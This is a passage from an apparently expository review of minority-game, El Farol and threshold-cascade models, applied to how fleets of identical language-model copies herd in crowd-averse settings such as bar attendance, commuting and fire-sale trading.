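The same count explains why short memories are so bad. With M = 2 and two tables per agent, the best-scoring of the eight tables attracts 15/64 of the population, or about 24 agents out of 101. Its opposite must have the worst score, and only agents who drew it twice will use it. That is 1/64 of the population, or one or two agents. Adding up all four pairs gives

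D² = N² × (14² + 10² + 6² + 2²)/64² ≈ 0.082N²

For 101 agents, this estimate is 837, about eight times the value of 101 expected if every agent chose by coin flip. The estimate is somewhat too high because tied scores spread agents over more tables.

In simulations with M = 5 or 6, many agents use the most popular table and many use its opposite, so their choices mostly cancel out. With much longer memories, there are more tables than agents, and hardly any table has more than one user. Crowds don't form, but few agents have an opposite to cancel their choices, so the swings return to the coin-flip level.

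Hart, Jefferies and colleagues, in *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*, compared the formula with simulations of 101 agents and found very good agreement at all memory lengths. In one test, they took the number of agents using each table from the simulation itself. This test confirms that opposed groups cancel as the formula assumes, but it doesn't predict the size of each group. They predicted the sizes separately with approximate formulas, which give an upper and a lower estimate for short memories.

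### The clone case

If all N agents have the same tables and scores and break ties in the same way, they all use the same table. Then n = N and n′ = 0, so the formula gives D² = N². This matches a direct calculation, since all N agents are on the same side in every round. For 101 agents, D² is 10,201, compared with 101 if they flipped coins.

Longer memory doesn't make clones' strategies more diverse. When α is large, agents are normally unlikely to hold the same table, because each drew its own at random. Clones all hold the same table, so giving a thousand copies of an AI model a longer price history increases the number of possible strategies, but the copies still all use the same one.

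A case that Manuca and colleagues worked out comes closer to copies with a little private randomness. They let every agent hold every possible table and toss its own coin to break ties. The first time a history occurs, each agent has equally good tables for both sides, so everyone tosses a coin and D² averages N. The next time, the best table for every agent is one that would have won before. All N agents choose the same side, and D² is N². The two situations alternate, so the average is

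(N + N²)/2 = N(N + 1)/2

For 101 agents, that variance is 5,151. Private coin tosses that only break ties therefore cut the variance to about half of what full cloning produces, which is still about 50 times what it would be if every agent chose by coin flip. Copies of a language model that see the same record may behave like these agents if sampling noise changes their choice only when the options look about equally good.

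The formula also shows how evenly a divided population has to split. If a share q of the agents always does the opposite of the rest, then

D² = N²(1 − 2q)²

The swings fall to the coin-flip level when q is within 1/(2√N) of one half. With 101 agents, q can be anywhere between about 45% and 55%. With 10,000, it has to be between 49.5% and 50.5%.

Clones can enlarge the swings even when they are a small part of the population. If 100 out of 10,000 agents move as a block while the other 9,900 toss coins, D² is 100² + 9,900, about twice what it would be without the block. The other agents might learn to take the opposite side, which would make the increase smaller.

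Marsili and his co-authors mention a contract that would solve the problem for any two players, in which they toss one coin and agree to take opposite sides whatever it shows. Both would keep to it, because it turns a game they lose on average into one where they break even. Agents in the minority game can't make this contract because they can't communicate, but the operator of a fleet of copies could impose it by having half of them reverse the common decision. For a bar with 60 seats and 100 customers, if 40 of the copies reversed the decision, attendance would be either 60 or 40, which never overfills the bar but often leaves seats empty.

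### What else calms a crowded game

Three changes to how agents use their tables also shrink the swings, even when the tables themselves are no more varied. All three stop agents from switching tables in unison.

**Random choice between tables.** Cavagna and colleagues introduced the thermal minority game in *A thermal model for adaptive competition in a market*. Its agents don't always use their best table. In the version that Challet and colleagues analyse, an agent uses a table with score U with a probability proportional to

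exp(ΓU)

The temperature is 1/Γ. A very large Γ gives the original game, and Γ = 0 makes the agent choose between its tables at random. Moderate temperatures reduced the swings, but only when α was below its critical value. At very high temperatures the benefit disappears, because choosing at random between random tables is on average no better than tossing coins.

Γ also determines how quickly agents react. When Γ is small, an agent's habits change only after many rounds of results. Below the critical value, the variance for these slow learners is never more than half the coin-flip level, while fast learners would crowd badly. For any one history, about half of the agents have two tables that agree, so their choice involves no chance. The remaining agents slowly shift their odds until the average margin is zero, and only they add random variation. This fits the simpler game that Chakraborti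 and colleagues describe, in which fast learners overshoot together.

*Mixed population Minority Game with generalized strategies* considers populations in which only some agents choose between tables at random. If the share of these agents is below a critical value, the swings in a crowded game stay above the coin-flip level at any temperature.

**Unequal starting scores.** Agents normally start with all their tables scored at zero. *Incorporating Inertia Into Multi-Agent Systems* reports, in its review of earlier work, that the swings drop sharply if the tables instead start with small random scores. Differences of about one point were enough for a population of 100. Marsili and his co-authors describe starting scores as prior beliefs about which table is better. These beliefs determine where the population settles when α is below its critical value, but have no long-run effect above it.

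Giving the tables different starting scores is the nearest thing in the standard game to a spread of thresholds. An agent whose favourite table starts three points ahead switches only after the other table has made up those three points, while its neighbour may switch after one, so agents switch at different times. The comparison is limited because the threshold here is a difference between two scores, not a forecast crowd size, and the agents still have different tables. If every agent's favourite table started too far ahead for the other to catch up, each agent would always use one table, and swings would be about as large as if agents chose by coin flip.

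**Allowing for one's own effect.** Suppose 51 agents choose A and 50 choose B, so B, the minority side, wins. All 51 losers give a point to their tables that had B. Yet if any one of them had chosen B, B would have had 51 agents and lost. Because the agents ignore how their own move would have changed the result, they overrate the tables they aren't using and keep switching to them.

Marsili and colleagues let agents score each table by the score it would have received if they had actually used it. This correction is tiny for any single agent, but it leads each agent to settle on one table and the population to reach a Nash equilibrium. With as many histories as agents (α = 1), the variance drops from about 35% of the coin-flip level to roughly 19%. The improvement is larger in what would otherwise be the crowded phase. Any small bonus for the table currently in use lowers the variance substantially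 in that phase, so agents don't need to calculate the correction exactly.

This correction would help clones much less. It assumes that one agent moves while the rest stay put, but when one clone moves, all of them do, so the real effect on the margin is N times as large as the correction allows for. A bonus for the current table would make clones switch less often, but they would still all be on the same side in every round.

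### How agents pick their rules in El Farol

Giving agents more strategies to choose from makes them more alike in the minority game. Whether this also happens in El Farol depends on how agents judge their rules. Cohen and Restrepo found that agents who pick the rule with the smallest squared error converge on the same rule as they get more rules to choose from. They also tested agents who pick the rule that would have most often led them to the correct decision, to go or stay home, in recent weeks. In both cases, all agents shared one threshold.

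Under this second method, which counts correct decisions, the swings became smaller as agents got more rules and a longer memory. With squared error, more rules for the same memory made the swings larger. This is probably because counting correct decisions produces many ties. Over ten weeks a rule can score only from 0 to 10, so an agent with many rules often has several tied for best and picks one at random. Squared error almost never produces a tie, and a single rule is best for everyone. But when agents judged rules by decisions and had very few rules and a short memory, attendance could settle above the threshold, so that everyone who went had a bad night every week.

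Cohen and Restrepo then let dissatisfied agents start over. Each week, an agent whose recent success rate had fallen below a set level had a 20% chance of drawing new rules, along with a new memory length and a new number of rules, each between half and one and a half times its original value. This brought attendance closer to the threshold under both methods of judging rules, especially where the swings had been large.

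They credit the improvement to greater variety among the agents. That is plausible, but redrawing also takes agents out of arrangements that work badly for them and leaves successful agents alone. That process could improve a population even if all agents kept the same memory length and number of rules. Their comparison of runs with and without redrawing can't separate the two explanations.

### Whether the differences last

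A designer who starts with a varied population needs to know whether learning will preserve the variety. In the standard minority game, the agents' strategy tables never change, so learning can't reduce their variety. Evolutionary versions let agents change their strategies, and one is especially relevant to copies because its agents all have the same forecast.

Johnson, Hui and two co-authors published that version in 1999. The shared forecast is the side that won the last time the current history occurred. Each agent has its own probability p of following the forecast, and otherwise does the opposite. An agent that loses too often draws a new p. Over time the population splits into a camp that nearly always follows the forecast and a camp that nearly always does the opposite. Hart and colleagues report that the two camps are similar in size and that the swings are smaller than if agents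 flipped coins, for memories of any length.

The decomposition of variance from the first section shows why a split helps. If p has an average of exactly one half across the agents, then in any round

average of D² = N(1 − 4·Var(p))

where Var(p) is the variance of p between agents. If everyone has p = 1/2, this is N, the coin-flip level. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is two thirds of N. If half the agents have p = 0 and the other half p = 1, it is zero. The average matters much more than the spread, however. If p has an average of p̄ instead of one half, the average of D² rises by about N²(2p̄ − 1)². Among 100 agents, a p̄ of 0.55 adds about as much to it as all the coin flips together. A lasting difference in one number per agent can thus replace a large stock of different strategies, as long as the differences balance.

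Rewards determine whether the camps form. Shahar Hod and Ehud Nakar later varied the ratio of the prize for winning to the fine for losing. When the fine was large enough relative to the prize, agents clustered around p = 1/2 instead of moving to the extremes. Their choices then resembled coin flips, and the group lost the benefit of opposed camps. Trading agents that are penalized heavily for losses might therefore lose their variety as they learn, even if they start with plenty.

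Learning in the El Farol bar problem can also make agents either differ or behave alike. Whitehead's agents, who repeat choices that have worked well for them, sort themselves into regular guests and people who stay at home. Cohen and Restrepo note in their survey of earlier work that other researchers let agents adjust their probability of going and found that all of them can end up with the same probability, equal to the bar's capacity divided by the number of agents. Attendance exactly matches capacity in the first case but still varies randomly in the second, because each of the hundred agents decides independently.

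Imitation reduces variety more than individual learning does. Cohen and Restrepo also cite studies in which attendance became more volatile and the bar was used less well when agents could collaborate or copy each other's successful strategies. Challet and Zhang got a similar result when they cloned the best player perfectly. A strategy in these games succeeds partly because few others use it, so copying it destroys its advantage. The same could happen if a company gave the instructions of its most profitable trading agent to all the others.

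## When spread thresholds can start a cascade

The bar and the minority game are both crowd-averse settings, where a choice becomes less valuable to an agent when others make it. Roads, queues and server slots work the same way. Li and Savit's *Induced Minority Dynamics in a Stock Market Model* adds the example of two suppliers with equal stocks of parts, where customers of the less popular supplier are more likely to get their orders filled. In crowd-seeking settings, a choice becomes more valuable when others make it. The paper's examples are armies and parties in Congress, where it is better to belong to the larger side.

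An asset market can reward agents for acting differently from each other or for acting alike. A bar that is only worth visiting when it isn't crowded is an example of the first kind. In an asset market, though, buying pays if others buy afterwards, and one agent's selling can lower the price enough to make others sell too. When sales trigger more sales, a spread of thresholds like the one that steadies attendance at the bar can turn a small loss into a crash.

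### Minority and majority payoffs in markets

Someone who buys today makes money only by selling for more later, and that depends on what other traders do in the meantime. The usual argument for treating a market as a minority game leaves this out. In that argument, sellers get the better deal when buyers outnumber them, because the price is high. But *Instability and Information* (2015) points out that a price is high or low only relative to some other price.

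Marsili (2001), in *Market mechanism and expectations in minority and majority games*, derived both kinds of game from the same market by changing only what traders expect. De Martino and Marsili give the details. All traders place their orders at once, and the price rises if there are more orders to buy than to sell. Each trader then predicts the next price from the last two:

expected next price = (1 − ψ) × current price + ψ × previous price

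Suppose the price has just risen from 100 to 104. A trader with ψ = 0.5 expects it to fall back to 102, and so expects to lose money if they bought at 104 with the crowd. If ψ is −0.5, the trader expects the price to reach 106 and the same purchase to make money. Traders with a positive ψ (contrarians) therefore want to be in the minority, while those with a negative ψ (trend-followers) want to be in the majority.

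Whether traders expect a price move to continue or to reverse, acting on that belief can make it come true. In a simple version without strategy tables, buying and selling balance on average if fewer than half of the traders are trend-followers. If more than half are, each group settles permanently on one side. With 60 trend-followers and 40 contrarians, for example, 60 may buy and 40 sell in every round, so the price keeps rising as the trend-followers expected. Copies of one AI model that all read a price rise as the start of a trend could create that trend if they made up most of the market.

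Adding a minority of trend-followers to a market of contrarians makes it steadier, because the two groups react to the same imbalance in opposite ways and their reactions partly cancel. Under this model's stability condition, a population with 40% trend-followers can learn five times as fast as an all-contrarian one before it starts to swing back and forth. Spreading out the contrarians' starting scores also raises this limit on learning speed, as in the simple minority game, because agents with strong initial leanings respond less to each result.

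Models with strategy tables also behave differently when the share of trend-followers, or of rounds that reward the majority, is near one half. De Martino and Marsili report that the phase in which public information does not help predict the price shrinks as trend-followers join and disappears when they make up half the population. Li and Savit had the game reward the majority in some rounds, chosen at random, and the minority in the rest. The minority game's usual dip in the swings vanished when slightly under half of the rounds rewarded the majority.

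Andersen and Sornette argued in *The $-Game* that the minority mechanism plays only a small part in real markets. In their "dollar game", a trader's payoff is its choice in the current round (+1 for buying, −1 for selling) times the next round's D, the sum of all traders' choices. The minority game uses the current round's D and the opposite sign.

In a simulated minority game with 501 agents, the agent with the best score consistently did badly in terms of wealth, while the one with the worst score did relatively well. When agents used the dollar payoff and could keep adding to their positions, the price went to infinity or zero within a few hundred rounds at most. Buying raised the price, which made buying look right, so a "stubborn majority" kept buying. When each agent could hold only one position at a time, the price moved much more like that of a real asset.

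Agents in the dollar game judge a purchase as if they had sold one round later, but they don't actually make the sale. Ferreira and Marsili identified this weakness in *Real payoffs and virtual trading in agent based market models* and made the agents complete each trade. If everyone trades in step, this round's buyers are the next round's sellers, so the imbalance D changes sign and the dollar payoff becomes the minority payoff. Even when two equal groups traded in alternate rounds, the swings resembled those of the minority game. The dollar game thus behaves like a majority game if imbalances tend to repeat from one round to the next, and like a minority game if they tend to reverse.

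Challet (2005), in *Inter-pattern speculation*, found both mechanisms in every completed trade, which he described as "two minority games, and one delayed majority game". A buyer pays more if others buy just before the order goes through. While the buyer holds the asset, buying by others raises its value. When the buyer sells, others selling at the same moment lower the price. The majority game, played while the buyer holds the asset, matters more the longer the holding period.

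This is the most convincing of these accounts because it explains when each of the simpler games is a fair approximation. It also suggests that copies that hold assets for months have a stronger incentive to follow the crowd than copies that trade every few seconds, although both kinds lose if all the copies rush to sell at once.

In Challet's simulations, agents who watched for the same pair of market patterns entered and left the market together once there were too many agents for the number of pairs, and price swings grew. He proposed giving agents different thresholds for the minimum return they require before trading, but he didn't show a simulation of this.

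### Thresholds that push back against the price

Li and Savit simulated a market with spread thresholds. Their agents judged a strategy by whether the majority did the same thing one round later. With this rule alone, most agents ended up permanently on the same side, which would drive a price to zero or infinity. Li and Savit then gave each agent its own fixed estimate of the asset's value, and agents refused to buy above their estimate or sell below it.

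When the price rises, the agents whose estimates lie between the old price and the new one can no longer buy, and some of them sell, which pushes the price back down. Over a range of settings, the market behaved much like a minority game, although the market's rules never directly reward being in the minority.

The imbalance between buyers and sellers follows an approximate rule:

next imbalance = current imbalance × (1 − d/λ)

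Here d is the number of agents' estimates per unit of log price, and λ is the imbalance that would move the log price by one unit. If d/λ is above 2, each imbalance is larger than the one before and has the opposite sign. With 101 agents, λ = 100 and a starting price of 100, the estimates must span at least about 78 to 129 to prevent this growth. A wider spread therefore stabilizes this market, as it does the bar. The result also depends on the agents' memory, since those that remembered only a few rounds could get stuck buying or selling.

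These thresholds work against price movements, because agents sell when the price is high. A stop-loss rule instead makes an agent sell after the price has fallen by a set amount, which pushes the price down further.

### Granovetter's riot

The standard model of thresholds that reinforce each other comes from sociology. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

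If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would riot. The two crowds are almost identical, but an observer would probably describe one as a mob and the other as peaceful citizens watching a single troublemaker.

This model uses the same curve as the bar, F(x), the share of people with thresholds at or below x. At the bar that share stays at home, but in the riot it joins in:

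next share rioting = F(current share rioting)

Too many people at the bar this week means fewer next week, whereas more rioters now means more rioters later.

Granovetter also used a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds with an average of 25 and varied its spread. As the standard deviation increased to 12.2, the number of rioters rose slowly to about six. Just above 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100. With still wider spreads it declined towards 50, because more people had thresholds too high for any crowd to reach. So we can't predict whether a cascade will spread just from knowing that thresholds vary.

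The outcome also depends on how a designer assigns the thresholds. If 100 people are a random sample from a large population with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99, there is a 37% chance that nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody starts the riot. There is a further 14% chance that the riot stops at one person because nobody has a threshold of 1. Two fleets of copies with thresholds drawn at random from the same distribution could likewise behave very differently.

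Random behaviour can carry a cascade past such gaps. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people occasionally act against their thresholds, with an average error rate of about 3%. They drew groups of 100 from Granovetter's distribution at its critical spread. Without errors, about a quarter of the groups had a nearly complete riot, but with errors, every group reached full participation within about 25 steps. Groups of 1,000 needed only about 10 steps.

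Errors could also start a riot in a group with no natural instigator, but they never stopped a riot that would otherwise have succeeded. So in a crowd-seeking setting, a little randomness in each agent's choices may make a cascade more likely, especially in a large fleet.

### A fire sale

The same chain can happen when falling prices trigger sales. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Each copy sells everything once the price has fallen by a certain percentage, its trigger, and then stays out of the market. If all the copies sell, they add 12 percentage points to the fall. Partial selling adds proportionately less, and nobody steps in to buy:

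total fall = initial shock + 12 × share of copies that have sold

If every copy sells once the price has fallen 10%, a 6% shock causes no selling and the fall stays at 6%. If the selling triggers are instead spread evenly from 5% to 15%, the same shock makes a tenth of the copies sell, which deepens the fall to 7.2%. Now 22% of the copies have reached their triggers, so the fall grows to 8.6%, then 10.4%, 12.4%, 14.9% and 17.9%. It ends at 18%, when every copy has sold.

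The chain keeps going because each extra point of decline triggers another tenth of the copies, whose selling adds 1.2 points. In general, a fall feeds on itself when

price effect of full selling × density of triggers > 1

where the density is the share of copies whose triggers lie within one percentage point. What counts is the density just beyond the current fall. If the copies with triggers between 7% and 9% had triggers of 15% instead, the 6% shock would stop at 8.4%, much as the riot stops at the missing threshold.

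The table shows the total fall for three strengths of price effect. In each cell, the first figure is for copies that all have a 10% trigger, and the second is for copies with triggers spread from 5% to 15%.

| Initial shock | Full selling adds 12 points | Full selling adds 6 points | Full selling adds 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| 6% | 6 / 18 | 6 / 7.5 | 6 / 6.25 |
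| 8% | 8 / 20 | 8 / 12.5 | 8 / 8.75 |
| 10% | 22 / 22 | 16 / 16 | 12 / 11.25 |
| 12% | 24 / 24 | 18 / 18 | 14 / 13.75 |

With the weakest price effect, spreading the triggers helps after a large shock. A 10% shock makes all the copies sell if they share a trigger, but only 62.5% of them if their triggers are spread. Spreading the triggers therefore reduces the price fall by three quarters of a percentage point, the same amount it adds to the fall after an 8% shock.

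A product below 1 is not enough to make spreading the triggers worthwhile. In the middle column the product is 0.6, so selling doesn't keep triggering more selling indefinitely, but any shock large enough to trigger identical copies also triggers all the copies with spread triggers.

While the fall stays within the range of the triggers, each extra point of initial shock adds 1/(1 − product) points to the total, which is 2.5 points in the middle column and 1.25 in the last. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) derive a multiplier of the same form for AI traders whose signals are correlated and whose predictions influence the prices they later learn from. Using the holdings of US investment managers from 2013 to 2024, they estimate that the quantity corresponding to the product is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger.

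These figures are well below the point where a price fall becomes self-sustaining. But Meng and Chen infer the strength of the feedback from how long prices stay away from estimated values. They acknowledge that any model of amplifying feedback has a multiplier of this form. Their estimate doesn't measure how closely traders' selling triggers are bunched.

### When spreading calms, does nothing or harms

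The effect of spreading agents' thresholds depends first on whether the agents act with a movement or against it. Bar-goers act against it when they stay home because they expect a crowd, as do investors who sell when the price rises above their own estimate of value. In such cases, spreading the thresholds reduces the swings, provided the spread is wide enough given how the agents forecast.

If agents reinforce the movement, the size of the shock matters too. Take triggers spread evenly over a range of width w, centred on the old common trigger, and let P be the number of points that full selling adds to the fall. Compared with identical triggers, spreading them then:

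- **does nothing** if the shock is too small to reach the lowest trigger, or so large that every copy sells either way;
- **harms** if the shock is above the lowest trigger but below the old common one, and if P is greater than w, every copy then sells;
- **calms** if the shock is at or above the old common trigger but below that trigger plus w/2 − P, which is possible only if P is less than half of w.

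With P = 12, spreading the triggers would not help after any shock unless the range were wider than 24 points. A range that wide, centred on 10%, would include triggers below zero, so some copies would sell before the price had fallen at all.

The harm comes entirely from the copies whose triggers the designer has lowered. Raising a trigger can't cause more selling in this model. If the triggers ran from 10% to 20% instead, shocks below 10% would still trigger no copies. With P = 2, a 12% shock would end in a fall of 12.5%, compared with 14% when all triggers are at 10%. The drawback is that clients whose copies have the highest triggers would hold a falling asset for longer.

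A single copy can have two different thresholds for selling. For example, it might sell when the price rises above its estimate of value and also when the price falls below its stop-loss. Spreading the value estimates across copies could steady the market in ordinary trading, but spreading the stop-losses in the same way could let a smaller shock set off a crash.

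## Sampling noise: do copies of one model act differently?

In most of the experiments from 2025 and 2026, copies of one model chose much more alike than people did, and a higher randomness setting changed little. A language model's output is partly random, so copies with the same threshold and information could still make different choices. If the randomness were large enough, a fleet would come close to the independent-choice benchmark without anyone designing differences into it.

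### From random words to random actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If its whole answer is a single token, "go" or "stay", the logistic curve introduced earlier gives the probability of going at temperature T:

P(go) = 1/(1 + exp(−g/T))

where g is the score of "go" minus the score of "stay". A copy with g = 0 tosses a fair coin at any temperature. A copy that goes with probability 0.99 at T = 1 has a g of about 4.6. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises that probability to 0.999, and raising it to 2, the top of the usual range, only brings it down to 0.91. To get to 0.60, which is roughly what the bar needs, the temperature would have to be above 11.

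So there can be a lot of sampling noise but almost no action noise, which is the randomness in what the agent finally does. The gap can widen when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because the random draws then change the wording of the reasoning. A thousand copies can each write a different argument for staying at home and all stay at home. Their actions differ only if different wordings lead to different conclusions.

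Sampling noise may do little to make copies of one model act differently. If copies that see the same news have the same action probabilities, and those probabilities are near 0 or 1, most copies will choose the same action even though each samples independently. For example, if each of 100 copies has a 0.99 probability of selling, on average only one will not sell. But the same news may not give every copy the same probabilities, and those probabilities may not be extreme.

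### When the same news means the same probabilities

Copies of a model with identical weights give identical probabilities for the same prompt, apart from small numerical differences between computers, but the probabilities may differ if the same news is presented in another format. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents on a circle read a description of where the others were and then advance, stay or move back. They froze 48 situations, described each in three ways, and queried GPT-5.4 mini repeatedly about each one.

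The distance between the resulting action probabilities can range from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Different descriptions of the same situation produced probabilities 0.34 apart on average. Repeated measurements with the same description were 0.09 apart, partly because each probability was estimated from 16 replies. Presenting the same numbers in a table moved the probabilities by 0.15 on average, although more than half of the situations showed no change. Adding irrelevant text moved them by 0.41.

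Two firms that run the same model on the same news could therefore get different behaviour by accident, just because they lay out the text differently. A single firm that sends every copy the same template can't count on this variation.

### How extreme the probabilities are

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models for action noise in a task with no opponent or prize. The prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. The test used nine probabilities, from 1% to 99%.

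When the two probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 chose the more likely letter in all 23,040 replies it gave without reasoning, across every temperature Foster kept. Of the three commercial models, which reasoned first, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also always chose the more likely letter. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies, where following the instruction would have produced about 166. On this evidence, an operator who tells 100 copies to visit the bar with probability two thirds should expect nearly all of them to go.

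Reasoning made the open-weight models more predictable too. Qwen3.8 missed the stated probabilities by an average of 9 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18 when it reasoned first. Without reasoning, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose the named letter 56% of the time when the instruction said 1%, so its replies varied but had little to do with the requested probability.

Copies may also answer each prompt identically even when each action's overall share is near one half. Foster had models play a game in which one set of prizes made the two actions equally attractive. Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster listed each action first equally often, so each was chosen in 50% of the replies overall, even though replies to the same prompt never varied.

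When the models could see their own past choices and were asked for a 50/50 mix over ten decisions, five of the six came close to the right total, but they did so by switching letters 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. One agent that alternates looks balanced over ten rounds, but a hundred copies alternating from the same first choice would all go to the bar one week and all stay away the next.

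The models could follow the stated probabilities when Foster gave them a tool that returned a random number. Their average error fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to between 1 and 3. If every copy drew its own number, a fleet could come close to the independent-choice benchmark. But in the game, where nobody told the models to randomise, some of them didn't bother with the tool. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the actions were equally attractive and in 7% when one prize was larger. (Flipping some actions at random outside the model would avoid this problem.)

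An earlier test suggests the same. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025), weaker models acted deterministically whatever the prompt. Stronger models played more randomly when told in the prompt that random play was the equilibrium, but stopped doing so against weak opponents.

### Fifty copies on two roads

The most detailed test of copies in a crowd-averse setting is a commuting game. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every morning for 60 rounds. If n of the N drivers take a road, the trip takes

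20 + 80n/N minutes

An even split gives everyone 60 minutes. If all the drivers choose by separate coin flips, chance imbalances raise the average to 60.8.

Each decision was a separate call to the model at temperature 0.7, without reasoning. The prompt explained the rules, listed the agent's own roads and travel times for the past five days, and asked it to consider how others might react. The researchers varied only the morning traffic broadcast. Agents received either no broadcast, yesterday's travel times on both roads, a tip naming the less crowded road, or the same tip with a warning that "many drivers are expected to see this same information" and switch.

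The table gives results for rounds 6 to 60, over ten runs of each condition.

| Broadcast | Drivers taking yesterday's emptier road | Drivers changing road each day | Median travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96% | 99% | 96.4 |
| travel times | 69% | 66% | 71.5 |
| tip | 54% | 71% | 64.4 |
| tip and warning | 4% | 7% | 94.8 |
| separate coin flips | 50% | 50% | 60.8 |

Without a broadcast, the agents chose roads based only on their own commutes, and they still herded. Their experiences differed in only a couple of ways at a time. In one run, all 29 drivers on the slower road switched and 19 of the 21 on the other road stayed, leaving 2 drivers on one road and 48 on the other. From then on, nearly all the drivers switched back and forth together.

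The warning kept most copies on the crowded road, apparently because each predicted that the others would rush to the emptier one. At a split of 47 to 3, a driver on the crowded road needed 95 minutes and could have cut that to 26 by switching alone, but few switched. Those that did nearly always went back the next day. The researchers extended all ten runs to 100 rounds, and the pattern persisted in every one.

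In the run examined, 89% of the reasons agents gave under the warning mentioned other drivers switching or crowding. Those reasons fit the explanation but can't confirm it, because the answer format put the route before the reason. Without prior reasoning, the model wrote its choice before justifying it.

Changing the broadcast at round 31 immediately changed the pattern. When travel times replaced the tip and warning, at least 96% of the agents chose the road that had been nearly empty, and it jammed. The swings shrank over the following rounds. In the opposite experiment, no agent took the recommended road when the warning arrived.

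#### What sampling contributed

Under the warning, an average of two drivers in 50 took the emptier road. If each driver did so independently with probability 0.04, the daily count would have a standard deviation of 1.4, and the recorded variation was only slightly larger. So sampling noise was present, but it typically changed the count by only a driver or two.

With the tip alone, the 50 copies followed it 54% of the time, close to a coin flip. But the share following it varied from day to day, with a variance about five times what independent choices would produce. By the variance formula for copies, at least four fifths of that variance came from the copies' probabilities moving together.

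Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 made little difference. In five runs with the warning, all five crowds still froze, and average travel time fell from 94.0 to 91.5 minutes. The share taking the emptier road rose from 4% to 6%. If every decision had carried the same 4% probability at the lower temperature, the formula above would predict a rise to about 10%. Most decisions were probably closer to certain than that, and the choices of the emptier road probably came mainly from a few situations where the model was undecided at either temperature.

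Even real randomness in agents' choices does not guarantee that they avoid herding. For comparison with the language models, Ezaki and colleagues simulated simple learners that estimated each road's travel time and tended to choose the faster one. When the estimates differed by ten minutes, a typical learner had about a 73% chance of choosing the road that seemed faster. The learners' trips averaged 61 minutes without a broadcast. When everyone received the same travel times, their estimates moved together and the average rose to 91 minutes, longer than the language models' average with the same information.

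#### Traits in the prompt, and differences between people

The commuting prompt also varied slightly between agents. About a third read that they were relaxed about commute time, a third that they cared as much as the average driver, and a third that they disliked slow traffic and reacted quickly to it. This is close to giving them different thresholds for switching roads, though in words rather than numbers.

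Ezaki and colleagues measured how often each agent in groups of 20 took the previously emptier road, and compared the spread between agents with the spread that chance alone would create among identical choosers. When the broadcast gave travel times, the standard deviation between agents was 0.09, against 0.08 expected from chance. With the warning, both figures were 0.03. An agent's tendency in the first half of a run only weakly predicted its tendency in the second half, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.23. The trait wording therefore did not produce large, lasting differences between agents. The experiment had no comparison without the traits, so it can't show whether they had a small effect.

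People varied far more than the GPT copies. A total of 240 people played the same game in rooms of 20, half of them given travel times and half the tip and warning. The standard deviations between people were 0.25 and 0.27, where chance would give 0.09, and the split-half correlations were 0.73 and 0.81. Some people nearly always followed the tip and others nearly always avoided it. Average travel time was about 62 minutes with either broadcast, the same as for 20 players choosing by coin flip. Groups of 20 GPT copies averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 with the warning.

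This measurement shows directly that people arrive with different policies of their own and copies of a stock model don't, which the market entry experiments with people could only suggest. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the people earned a bonus for short commutes and only the agents were asked to think about how others would react. The experiment also doesn't prove that variety kept the people balanced, since nobody tested a group of people who all had the same tendency.

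### Reasoning and other models

The researchers repeated the tip and the warning with other settings and models. The table gives averages over five runs each.

| Model and setting | Travel time, tip | Travel time, tip and warning | Drivers taking the emptier road, tip / warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, temperature 0.7 | 65.2 | 94.0 | 56% / 4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, temperature 1.0 | 63.9 | 91.5 | 50% / 6% |
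| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 | 69% / 26% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 | 58% / 21% |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 | 35% / 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (its default) | 92.4 | 89.5 | 5% / 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 26% / 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 | 24% / 13% |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini a good deal under the warning, and no crowd of reasoning copies froze. Reasoning moved the copies' shared policy closer to an even split, but it did not make the copies differ more from one another. Their tendencies varied slightly less than chance alone would produce among identical choosers.

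That success is fragile. At its default reasoning setting, the newer model, GPT-6 Luna, froze in all ten runs, and the bare tip was enough to cause it. In the run examined, 88% of its reasons under the tip mentioned other drivers' reactions, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini. A model that more readily works out what other drivers will do can still end up on the crowded road, because they are all reasoning the same way.

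Claude and Gemini avoided the recommended road even before the warning, and the warning strengthened this tendency. It added only about 3 minutes for Claude and 5 for Gemini, because it also made their choices steadier from day to day, which offset part of the delay. Whether the full freeze occurs therefore depends on the model, and a designer who tests one model's crowd behaviour can't assume that its successor will behave the same way.

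Changing the temperature may not be an available remedy. Ezaki and colleagues did not set a temperature for their reasoning requests or for any request to GPT-6 Luna, so any randomness in those copies came from the provider's default.

### Warning only some of the copies

One of the commuting experiments tests policy diversity directly. The researchers gave some of the 50 GPT-5.4 mini agents the tip and warning, and gave the rest yesterday's travel times. All 50 still ran the same weights at the same temperature.

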